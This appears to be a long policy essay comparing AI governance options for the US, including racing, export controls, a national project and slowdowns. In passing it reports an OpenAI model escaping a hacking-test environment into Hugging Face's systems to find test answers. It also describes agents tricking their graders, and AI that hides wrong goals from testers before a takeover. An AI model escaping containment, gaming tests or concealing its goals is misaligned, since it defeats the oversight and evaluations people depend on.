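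Light-Touch is similar to today's world, in which private companies develop AI and the government interferes little. In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development everywhere. In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold each other back by threatening to wreck rival AI projects. In Off Switch and Halt, which Barnett and Scher favour, countries first build the technical and legal means to stop AI development. They later use those means to halt development until researchers have good reason to think they can continue safely, which may take decades.

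Barnett and Scher draw the scenarios as a tree because one can turn into another. They have seen no credible account of how Light-Touch could last, as they expect governments to want more control once AI becomes important to their armies and economies. Light-Touch can lead to a National Project or to an Off Switch. If the leaders of a National Project recognise that their strategy is too dangerous, they can abandon it for a safer one. Countries that have been threatening each other's projects can negotiate an Off Switch agreement with verification. Barnett and Scher assume that everyone avoids catastrophe at each step, so the tree doesn't show how likely each move is to go well. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both Light-Touch and the National Project.

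Light-Touch corresponds to Plan D, although the two groups disagree about how it ends. Barnett and Scher expect governments to step in eventually. In Plan D, superintelligence arrives about a year after AI takes over coding, so a light-touch arrangement could last until then even if it can't last in the long run. Plan C has no branch in the tree. A company that slowed down voluntarily would still be in the Light-Touch world, and Plan C+ would go somewhat beyond Light-Touch.

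In both the National Project and Plan B, the government takes charge of American AI development and tries to stay ahead of every other country. But the National Project is a race for control, while Plan B uses sabotage to gain time for safety work. If a president carried out the sabotage and then kept racing, Plan B would become much more like the National Project, and *AI 2040* warns that this could easily happen.

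The Halt matches Plan S fairly well. Plan A falls between the Off Switch and the Halt because it uses similar controls and begins with a pause, but restarts research after about a year. That is far sooner than Barnett and Scher would expect researchers to be confident that restarting was safe.

Threat of Sabotage has no counterpart among the five options. In Plan B, the United States attacks China's projects to get ahead, and both countries escalate. In Threat of Sabotage, the danger of attack slows everyone, including the United States, without an agreement. Plan A includes what Mowshowitz calls a version of the same kind of deterrence. The US and China each put new datacentres where the other could easily threaten them, so that each would lose compute if the agreement collapsed. But the two countries need an agreement before they can build those datacentres. A president might also drift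 into mutual threats without choosing them, and a list of five deliberate choices makes that possibility easy to overlook.

*AI 2040* has one main fork, but a president could also move between its options. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that it might be good to start with domestic regulation and expand it into international coordination, which would mean moving from Plan C+ to Plan A. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that Plan A would work as written, but he says in comments quoted by Mowshowitz that it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

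Some of these moves get harder with time. Marsh accepts that the US and China could still make a deal after racing for years, but by then there would be far more chips to find, and China would make more of its own. He wants the US government to start early on a registry of AI chips and a plan to convert datacentres so they can run approved models but not train new ones. Both would also be useful parts of Barnett and Scher's Off Switch. If neither existed by January 2029, a president who wanted Plan A or Plan S would have to create both during the last year before AI takes over coding.

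## The case for racing with light regulation

Plan D requires less of a president than any other option. It needs no chip registry or treaty, and whoever takes office in January 2029 could adopt it by leaving the companies alone. People defend it for two reasons. Some think AI will determine which country dominates the world, so the United States has to develop advanced AI first. Others think AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, and expect no explosive progress that a government would need to slow down.

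### Getting there first

The Trump administration made the case for racing in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The epigraph, signed by President Trump, sets the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and the introduction calls on the country to win "just like we won the space race" (Goodwin, 2025). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the longest part of the plan concerns domestic innovation, and the plan directs the White House budget office to identify regulations to revise or repeal. Axios (2025) described the plan as a green light for companies to move as fast as they want. The plan also uses federal money to discourage states from passing AI laws, though the American Action Forum cautions that its influence will be limited unless Congress legislates.

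The race is urgent because the American lead over China is small. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", put it at six to nine months in June 2026 and warned that the US could lose it through overregulation, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. A rule that delayed American companies by three months would use up a third to a half of that lead if China didn't slow down.

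Supporters also distrust rules written in advance. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) argues that compliance checklists are the wrong way to govern a technological revolution, and that the government should deal with real harms as they emerge. Light regulation still allows some safety work. The Action Plan calls for better testing of AI systems and responses to cyber incidents, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*.

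In September 2026 the administration had to defend this position against the companies it was supposed to help. On 12 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google's AI business said they supported a coordinated slowdown, as Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) reported in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*. Trump answered the next day that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen", and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details, and he suggested that winning would help with the risks, according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). His allies called the warnings overblown or self-serving, as Garekar (2026) explained in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. There is some reason to suspect self-interest, since a slowdown agreed among market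 leaders could easily benefit them.

It is less clear why winning would make AI safer. The best explanation is probably that a comfortable lead gives a country time to be careful near the end of the race. But this only helps if someone takes that time, and a president who persuaded the leading company to do so would have moved from Plan D to Plan C.

The case for racing also assumes that China won't slow down whatever America does. Gold (2026) found in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Trump's officials don't all agree with him either. By October, Curi (2026) described "fiercely divided" Cabinet factions in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*.

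### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) start from the opposite view, that AI is a tool people can control and that its largest effects on the economy and society will take decades. Calling AI "normal" doesn't mean they think it is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

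Their timetable rests on the difference between inventing something and using it. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as a language model, from the products companies build with it, such as a code editor. Early adoption follows, and then adaptation, when people change how they work to suit the technology. A model can improve in a few months, but the later stages run into court cases, safety rules and old computer systems. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, technologik complains that people dismiss these obstacles with a remark about competitive pressure. Benchmarks mostly measure the method, so a model that passes a law exam may still be of limited use in a law firm.

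Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea, because people owe their power more to tools than to raw intelligence. Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, reacted similarly to *AI 2040*, calling it "so implausible to me that I'm not sure where to start" in comments quoted by Mowshowitz. Lee described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence probably is coming soon, but he agrees that anyone who doesn't expect it should oppose Plan A, because on their view it would impose heavy burdens to prevent something that wasn't going to happen.

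This argument is a good reason not to slow down, but it gives little support for racing. If AI changes the world over decades, a nine-month lead hardly matters, so there is little reason to give up much to keep it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for accidents and misuse, and they oppose trying to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted actors. A president who shared their view could still adopt Trump's policy, but would need different reasons from his.

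The AI Futures Project has an answer to the argument about slow adoption. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones to avoid many of the obstacles, as dkalish points out in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. More importantly, AI companies don't have to wait for hospitals or courts to adopt AI before automating their own research. A sceptic therefore also needs to explain why automation won't greatly speed up AI research.

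Epoch AI, a research institute, gives a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would be fast. Such an explosion depends on better algorithms letting a company run ever more AI researchers on the same chips, but extra researchers help only if they can work at the same time. If half the work on a project has to be done in sequence, adding researchers can at most double its speed. AI researchers may think faster than people, which would shorten the sequential part, but they would still have to wait for long experiments to finish. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* similarly concludes that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff.

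AI progress could also slow if AI can't learn everything it needs in a laboratory, a possibility *Lab vs. Life* raises in its analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor. Kokotajlo partly agrees. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he says the strongest remaining reason to expect a plateau is that AI needs far more examples than a person does to learn a new task. He thinks this matters less for AI research, where companies can record thousands of employees and hundreds of thousands of AI agents at work, and can easily check which experiments produced a better model.

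### A future in which the fork never becomes urgent

In some of the five scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations published in July 2025, no president has to choose between Plans A and D. The scenarios range from a new AI winter, in which investment collapses, to an intelligence explosion. In Big AI, agents become very capable but still need human oversight, and deepfake crises push the US to restrict open models. A few companies then dominate. In one ending, they have so much control over AI that even governments can't challenge them, although nobody has built superintelligence.

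Of the scenarios, Plateau comes closest to a world where AI is a normal technology. Companies run out of good training data, and making models larger improves them less and less. Agents lose track of long tasks and learn to trick the software that grades them. Investors lose interest, and by early 2027 most officials have stopped talking about an arms race because they no longer expect AI to give either country a decisive military advantage. If the last big training run disappoints, AI is just another tool by 2029.

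If the run succeeds, the AI problem facing the president elected in 2028 is crime. A company releases a powerful model for anyone to download, with safeguards against misuse. By December 2027 outsiders have removed the safeguards, and hackers are soon attacking shops and local governments. The US, the EU and China pass matching laws against publishing the largest models, but nobody can recall the copies already online. This counts against the advice to deal with harms as they emerge, because no government could undo this harm, even in a world where AI has otherwise progressed slowly.

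In 2026, AI capabilities kept improving and money kept coming in, contrary to several of the Plateau's assumptions. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the length of the coding tasks models can complete alone, as measured by the AI testing organisation METR, had grown exponentially for years. OpenAI's revenue was tripling each year, and Anthropic's was growing faster.

The scenario was partly right about agents. During a hacking test in 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for the test answers. The model cheated, as the Centre had predicted agents would, but it carried out a long and difficult series of steps to do so.

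None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that AI would affect society slowly, not that models would stop improving. In a later companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that people came round to their view after OpenAI's disappointing release of GPT-5. They wrote that one product shouldn't change anybody's mind about the direction of AI, a caution that also applies to impressive releases.

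### A year from automated coder to superintelligence

In Plan D's story, the companies call their race "responsible scaling". They publish long documents about their models and brief the executive branch and outside auditors. Kokotajlo describes them putting AI in charge of research datacentres, and working with the government to put it in charge of weapons design and robot factories. Hamamoto lists the date of each stage and how fast software research would be compared with today. The last column converts that speed into the amount of ordinary research a company would complete in a day.

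| Date | What AI can do | Research speed | One day's work equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2030 | Automate coding | 5 times | 5 days |
| Mid-2030 | Outperform human AI researchers | 25 times | 25 days |
| Late 2030 | Outperform top experts in every field | 250 times | 8 months |
| Late 2030 | Do AI research at a superintelligent level | 2,000 times | 5½ years |
| Early 2031 | Superintelligence | 10,000 times | 27 years |

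The early steps are easier to believe. An automated coder that makes research five times faster is a large claim, but a familiar kind. The jump from 25 times to 2,000 times takes about half a year, and the companies would have to overcome the limits on parallel work that Epoch AI describes. If they couldn't, they might spend years at 25 times, and people would have much longer to react.

In the AI Futures Project's comparison of the plans, Plan D gets 200 researcher-years of safety work, compared with a million under Plan A. From early 2031, the story continues much like the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which AI kills humanity.

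### Three objections, and the replies to them

The AI Futures Project calls Plan D "atrocious", first because it doesn't expect companies to keep control of their AI through an intelligence explosion at close to full speed. In the interview, Kokotajlo imagines people supervising a kind of AI that another AI invented the week before, and relying on it to explain its own work. If it had the wrong goals and understood its situation, it could hide them until it no longer needed to, so testing might not reveal the problem. The project's six writers disagree about how likely companies are to lose control. One puts the chance at about 40 per cent, lower than the others do.

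Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that engineers have many ways to control a machine without first giving it perfect values. They can monitor it, limit what it can reach and build in circuit breakers that shut it off. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends a range of such measures. The Hugging Face incident offers some support to both sides. OpenAI failed to contain its model, but Hugging Face noticed the attack and told OpenAI. A warning helps only if people have time to act on it, which seems realistic when AI improves at an ordinary pace but much less so when five years of research happen in a day.

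Even if the companies keep control of the AI, someone has to decide what it will do. The AI Futures Project fears that a tiny group, or one person, would command the world's only superintelligences for some months and could use them to take over. It suspects that company leaders understand this and continue because they trust themselves more than they trust Xi Jinping or one another. Kokotajlo also worries about a nearer danger, that in 2028, when many voters will get their news through chatbots, a company could give those chatbots a slight political bias that nobody would notice.

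Supporters of light regulation can reply that competition is the best protection against concentrated power. The Action Plan encourages open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* welcomes that. Strict controls could also concentrate power. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that keeping AI in a few hands has this effect, and Séb Krier, a commentator on AI policy, has criticised *AI 2040* for expanding state power in the name of transparency.

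This reply is strong while several companies are close together and research moves at a normal speed, but much weaker during an explosion. If research ran 250 times faster than today, a one-month lead would equal about 21 years of research at today's pace.

The remaining objection is that racing could start a war, because China, Russia, India, Brazil and the European countries would realise that America was about to become far stronger than everyone else. Kokotajlo asks what Vladimir Putin would do if he thought AI might find a way to neutralise his nuclear weapons within months. Other governments would fear America's "unchallenged" dominance, and they would have the strongest reason to attack just before America achieved it. A defender of racing might reply that American strength deters attacks, and that slowing down would only leave Washington afraid of Beijing instead. Someone who believes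 AI is a normal technology has a better answer, which is that AI will never shift the balance of power suddenly, so no government needs to strike first.

All three replies are stronger if there is no intelligence explosion, so officials who defend Plan D because they think AI will decide who dominates the world can't easily use them.

### Evidence that would separate the two camps

Economic statistics won't settle the disagreement soon. Both camps could expect offices and hospitals to change slowly over the next few years, since the AI Futures Project expects the intelligence explosion to begin inside AI companies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) that automation could greatly speed up AI research while most of the public and most policymakers hardly notice. It says commentators would then conclude that the predictions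 had failed.

A better test is how quickly research speeds up as AI does more of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but cautions that fully autonomous self-improvement is not inevitable. Research progress may have increased much less than code output. A more informative measure would be how fast the computing needed to reach a given level of ability is falling, and whether that fall is accelerating.

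Forethought, a research group, examines whether better software could drive an explosion in AI progress without any new chips. That depends on whether doubling all the research a company has ever done would more than double its software's efficiency. If it would, the company can run more than twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and the next doubling arrives sooner. If efficiency improves by less than that, each doubling takes longer than the last and there is no explosion. Companies could test Epoch AI's argument directly by giving a project ten times as many agents and measuring how much sooner it finishes.

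A few companies hold most of this evidence, and under Plan D the government would see little of it beyond model documents and briefings. A president who chose light regulation because he expected no intelligence explosion might learn that he was wrong only when AI had taken over the coding, about a year before superintelligence. Requiring companies to report how fast their research is moving would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that policymakers prioritize reducing uncertainty.

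## The case for building a lead over China

Some people who expect AI to become dangerously powerful still don't want the next president to begin by slowing it down. They think the outcome depends mostly on how far ahead the United States is when AI becomes able to shift the balance of power between countries. An American company whose Chinese rival is a month behind has to choose between skipping safety tests and losing, while a two-year lead gives the company time for the tests and Washington time to write rules and negotiate.

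Plan D relies mainly on the speed of American companies to keep America ahead. Supporters of a larger lead also want the government to hold China back. The milder proposals would restrict what Chinese developers can buy and copy. Under the more forceful ones, the president would take control of the American companies and sabotage Chinese projects.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the milder case. It describes two possible worlds in 2028. The company expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" by then.

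In the first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a far more capable model, China has no equivalent until 2029 or 2030. Much of the world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies. American security teams use the best models to repair software before Chinese hackers can break in.

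In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. They are slightly less capable but cheap, and the Chinese government gets them into its economy and armed forces faster than the US government does with American models. Huawei and Alibaba datacentres spread through poorer countries, and Chinese hackers gain access to critical infrastructure in most of the world.

Which scenario comes about depends on American policy. China has talented researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but it is short of chips. US export controls bar the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the machinery for making them. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

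According to Anthropic, Chinese developers still stay close, partly because they continue to get access to American chips. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in South-East Asian datacentres. The controls don't prevent this, because they cover chip sales but not remote use.

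Chinese developers also copy American models through distillation. A developer opens thousands of fraudulent accounts with an American company, collects answers from the company's model and trains its own model to imitate them. The copy performs nearly as well as the original at a fraction of the cost.

In the first scenario, the government pays for more enforcement against smugglers, closes the remote-access gap and tightens the rules on chipmaking equipment. Congress clarifies that distillation attacks are illegal, and American companies share evidence about these attacks. The government also promotes American AI abroad so that other countries don't come to depend on Chinese systems. In the second scenario, officials leave the gaps open or loosen the controls.

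Anthropic would benefit from these policies because they would weaken its Chinese competitors. Its paper also describes few of the moves that lead to its two versions of 2028. In both versions, Beijing neither retaliates against tighter controls nor offers a deal to escape them. In *Plan A*, a post about further research, Larsen (2026) complained that nobody had publicly worked through any rival to *AI 2040*'s plan as a scenario in nearly as much depth, and Anthropic's paper deserves that criticism.

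### The lead and the chip rules in 2026

Around the start of 2026, *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, put the American lead over China at seven months. Anthropic put it at "at least several months" in May. David Sacks estimated six to nine months in June, and Kokotajlo estimated about six in August. Anthropic's target is two to four times Kokotajlo's estimate.

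These are rough judgements. Barnett and Scher list how to measure the lead as an open research question, and outsiders can compare only the models that companies release. A company's unreleased models might put it much further ahead, or less far ahead.

America's advantage in chips is larger than its lead in models would suggest. According to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), the US controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, five times China's 15 per cent. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is that ten times the compute makes research about three times as fast, so five times the compute should make it about twice as fast. At that speed, the US should add a year to its lead every year. The 2026 estimates don't show the lead growing nearly that fast, so Chinese developers are probably getting a lot of help from American chips and models, as Anthropic says. But some of that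 help may come from published research, which export controls don't stop.

Anthropic cites a study which found that, with tighter restrictions, America would have about eleven times as much compute as China. By the same rule, American research would then be about three times as fast. This is a reason to think a longer lead is possible, though the calculation is little help in estimating how quickly the lead would grow.

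The United States was tightening some export controls and loosening others. The Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips in China, which McGuire estimated could advance China's domestic computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone. Defenders of such sales usually argue that they keep China dependent on American chips. Michael Horowitz, in the same collection by McGuire and colleagues, considers the effect an open question but would bet that the sales help Chinese companies compete.

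In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 to tighten the rules by closing the remote-access gap, but by May the Senate still hadn't passed the bill. A House committee unanimously approved a separate bill against distillation attacks. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a dispute in June in which the government applied its controls to an American company's model, Anthropic's Fable 5. At the end of the year, China's best open models were still some months behind the leading American ones.

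### What a twelve-month lead buys

Anthropic's main safety argument is that a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly, and governments to avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers do less safety work, so the world would be more dangerous if they led. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. In a US government test that used a common trick for getting past safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

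Plan B uses the lead more directly. In Marsh's version, the US builds the most capable AI that people can still control, then stops and has that AI work on alignment until China gets close. How much research this allows depends on what China does in the meantime.

Suppose the American project is 12 months ahead, meaning a Chinese rival working at its present pace would need a year to build an equally capable model. Suppose also that AI makes safety research five times as fast, the speed-up *AI 2040* gives for coding automation.

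| What the rival does | Time until it catches up | Safety research done by then, at the normal pace |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its present pace | 12 months | 5 years |
| Doubles its pace by copying American models' answers | 6 months | 2½ years |
| Automates its own research and goes five times as fast | About 10 weeks | 1 year |
| Steals the American model | None | None |

If both countries speed up equally, a year's lead allows only a year's worth of research. That research would still be useful, but people would have to supervise it and act on it in about ten weeks. The pause would be longer if the Americans kept their best model in-house, because a rival can't copy the answers of a model it can't use.

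Theft could make the lead worthless. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI developer. Even after a theft, America's advantage in chips would offer some protection. A thief with a fifth of America's compute could match the stolen model's abilities, but would have fewer chips to run copies of it as researchers, and so would fall behind again once the Americans resumed development.

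The safety figures are probably too optimistic. It is easier to check whether a new method makes a model more capable than whether it makes a model trustworthy, so AI may speed up safety research less than other research. The people in charge would also rely on an AI to work out how to tell whether AIs like it are safe.

Then somebody has to decide to stop, and the AI Futures Project expects the winner of a race neither to have much of a lead nor to slow down voluntarily. Anthropic's better version of 2028 gives some support to this doubt, because the American lead in it is still growing, whereas a pause would shrink it. Anthropic says the lead gives democracies "breathing room", but mostly to set rules and norms.

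The company also expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. Jessica Brandt, one of McGuire's co-authors, likewise compares the competition to a decathlon. If they are right, there will be no obvious moment when a government can safely give up some of its lead, and every pause will look like a concession to China.

### The national project and Plan B

A government that doesn't trust companies to protect the lead or use it well could run AI development itself. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI. One attraction is that a single project would be easier to guard than several companies.

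In the US National Project, one of Barnett and Scher's four scenarios, the government has to stay ahead of other countries, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and avoid both war and misaligned AI. It must then turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage over everyone else, without letting anyone inside the project seize power. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low, because few people would have access to the AI. They rate the risks of losing control, war and a permanent bad regime as high.

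Other proposals would include allies and build the project gradually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership between companies and allied governments. It would start with a pilot, and governments would invest more depending on the results. They would later absorb the remaining AI projects and finally make agreements with adversaries.

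Plan B moves much faster. In *AI 2040*'s story, the new president merges the companies' projects and offers access to the best AI and a share of the benefits to countries that join the American coalition and follow its rules. Other governments ask how they can check that America is following the rules too. Washington has no good answer, because it won't let foreign inspectors into its datacentres.

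In the scenario Hamamoto recounts, the United States and China move from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, each afraid that the other will get to superintelligence first. By 2031, the US president has two bad options: hand the work over to AIs that people may not be able to control, or escalate towards war.

The AI Futures Project has "complicated feelings" about this plan, which might allow a longer slowdown than Plan C. Hamamoto reports Lifland's estimates of the time between AI that automates coding and AI capable of taking over: about one year in Plan D, a year and a half with domestic regulation, two years with cyber sabotage and three with physical attacks. Yet Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover at 50 per cent under Plan B and 45 per cent under domestic regulation. He isn't confident in the exact numbers, but five percentage points would be a small gain from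 attacking another nuclear power.

If the president carried out the sabotage but not the pause, the result would combine the dangers of Plan D with earlier escalation and more presidential power.

### War, power and a way out

Plan B creates a security dilemma, in which one country's attempt to protect itself makes its rival feel less safe, and the rival's response makes both worse off. Even if an American president sincerely wanted two more years for safety research, Chinese leaders would have no way to check that. They would see attacks on their datacentres and a secret project that could soon let the United States dominate them.

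Anthropic responds that an overwhelming American advantage deters aggression. That may be true once the lead exists, but America would have to build it while China could still respond. Export controls are a much less provocative way to do that than sabotage, so the danger of war is a stronger objection to Plan B than to Anthropic's proposals. Export controls still carry risks, though. Marsh warns that measures that improve America's ability to race can worsen the security dilemma, and reports that opinions within the AI Futures Project differ on whether export controls are good or bad.

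A national project would also concentrate power in the presidency. Leaders could claim, perhaps correctly, that they needed exclusive access to the best models for strategic reasons and that transparency would slow America down. Supporters can reply that someone will control the most powerful AI in any race, and that an elected government has a better right to it than a company or the Chinese Communist Party.

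*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests some protections. A team independent of the people managing the risk of catastrophe would estimate that risk at each stage. The project would also prepare for an attempted power grab from inside and develop technology for verifying a future international agreement. These ideas are sensible, but a president who controlled the whole project could ignore them unless Congress or the courts had the power to intervene.

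It is also unclear how the race ends, though Marsh describes a few possibilities. America could use AI that people still control to impose its will on China and everyone else, or it could hand control to AIs that might be misaligned. China might see either outcome coming and escalate first. The two countries could still make a deal, but with less reliable information and more at stake than if they had negotiated earlier.

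Anthropic thinks a large lead would make such a deal more likely, because it would give Washington leverage over Beijing. Marsh thinks this could work, since a government compares any deal with what it expects to get without one, and a larger American lead makes racing less attractive to China. But the lead also makes racing more attractive to America. It helps if Washington wants a deal and Beijing is stalling, but if both were ready to sign, Washington might walk away because of its lead, as the President does in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

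## The case for slowing American companies first

The companies with the most capable AI are American, and the federal government can regulate them on its own. A president who wants more time for safety could therefore slow them down without sabotaging China or waiting for an agreement with Beijing. People who favour this approach think America's lead is large enough to give some of it up, and that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. They disagree about whether the companies could slow down voluntarily or would need a law.

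### What a company can do alone

The voluntary pause in Plan C of *AI 2040* can't last much longer than the leading company's lead, because after that a company that didn't pause will have the most advanced AI.

The president in the story hears that 20 per cent of compute can go to safety while America stays ahead, which is believable. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb for compute and research speed, a company that gave up a fifth of its compute would slow its research by only about 10 per cent, losing five or six weeks over a year. But such a small slowdown would give safety researchers hardly any more time, though they would have far more compute.

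Several careful companies could pause together, as Alexander (2026) explains in *Against SURA*. If two companies that take alignment seriously are both ahead of a third that doesn't, they can stop for as long as their joint lead lasts. He wants them to stop at the last moment, when their AI is on the brink of superintelligence and most useful for alignment research. He calls this dangerous and would much rather have a global pause, but he can't think of a better plan without one. He objects to campaigners who say a careful company must stop immediately whatever its rivals do, because they have no plan if the others keep racing.

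Plan C+ solves part of this problem by legally requiring every American company to slow down. None of them then loses to an American rival by being careful, and only foreign companies can take advantage. The gain is modest, about six months more than under Plan D by Lifland's estimates.

### The companies ask for a brake

In 2026, people inside the AI companies began to ask publicly for something like this. On 28 July their employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The count later reached 1,324, and Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that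 week that he had discussed the "need" to slow down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the industry was coming to agree that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no company could risk going first.

The signatories wanted an international effort, and they asked for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown itself. Some sympathetic readers weren't sure a slowdown would be needed. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the think tank Institute for Progress, accepted in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that companies were moving quickly towards automated AI research, but they were less sure how much faster AI would improve as a result.

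By September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was convinced that AI was helping to build its own successors. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this had made AI advance "drastically faster" since about the summer. The Hugging Face incident also worried him, because he feared that a similar swarm of more capable AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

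Amodei had seen little sense in earlier calls for a pause because nobody could have used the time well. He compared studying the safety of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are capable enough to deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek wider agreements.

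The heads of Microsoft and the main rival AI companies backed him within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Some people who want more regulation were also critical. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

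Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox in July that America could regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. On 30 September he warned a Senate subcommittee that AI research might soon be fully automated.

Anthropic acted on its own in November by moving the initial training of its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models and was moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and security work.

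This comes close to Plan C, which requires only a month's slowdown by the leading company. But a company can keep improving an existing model while it delays training a new one, so a six-week delay may set it back by less than six weeks. Amodei also describes these steps as experiments, which Anthropic could end if a rival caught up.

### The antitrust problem

A joint pause would be harder than a pause by one company, partly because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. An agreement to delay better models could look like such a limit. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

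On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

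The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered didn't want Congress to pass a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Executives who praise the same idea in public haven't necessarily agreed to anything, so the subscribers may struggle to prove their case. The suit could still discourage the specific promises a joint pause would need, such as those about which models it covers and when everyone may restart. Guidance might be enough to let companies share safety research, but a shared limit on development is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. Plan C+ largely avoids this problem because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with one another.

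### Four rules the government could impose

In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested what such a law might contain. The project's staff spent about a week on the paper and call its four proposals tentative. They would introduce them roughly in order of difficulty, choosing between the second and third.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. The government could require companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers, and leave idle whatever they couldn't sell. They would keep earning money but have no compute left for training. This needs almost no preparation, and the project sees it as a stopgap. A company that expected the rule could generate a large stock of training data beforehand, to use when the pause ended. Its engineers could also keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, so that the same chips did more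 once training resumed.

A longer-lasting rule would set minimum shares of compute. In the project's example, at least 70 per cent serves customers and at least 25 per cent goes to safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for making AI more capable. Some safety work also improves capabilities, and the project assumes this is worth another 5 per cent. A company that had been using half its compute for research would then have the equivalent of 10 per cent, a fifth as much. It would still progress about half as fast as before, by Kokotajlo's rule of thumb.

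Companies could get around the customer share by selling compute to a friendly firm that used it to produce training data and sent it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban them from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and would place auditors inside the companies to check.

The safety share is harder to police because a lot of research improves both safety and capabilities. The project would make companies publish the code and results, so a company that used the safety share to build better models would pay the full cost and give its competitors the benefit. But those competitors include Chinese companies. A company that has to publish everything may also keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, which would make them less useful. The project would start the share at 5 per cent and raise it only if the arrangement produced more safety progress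 than capability progress.

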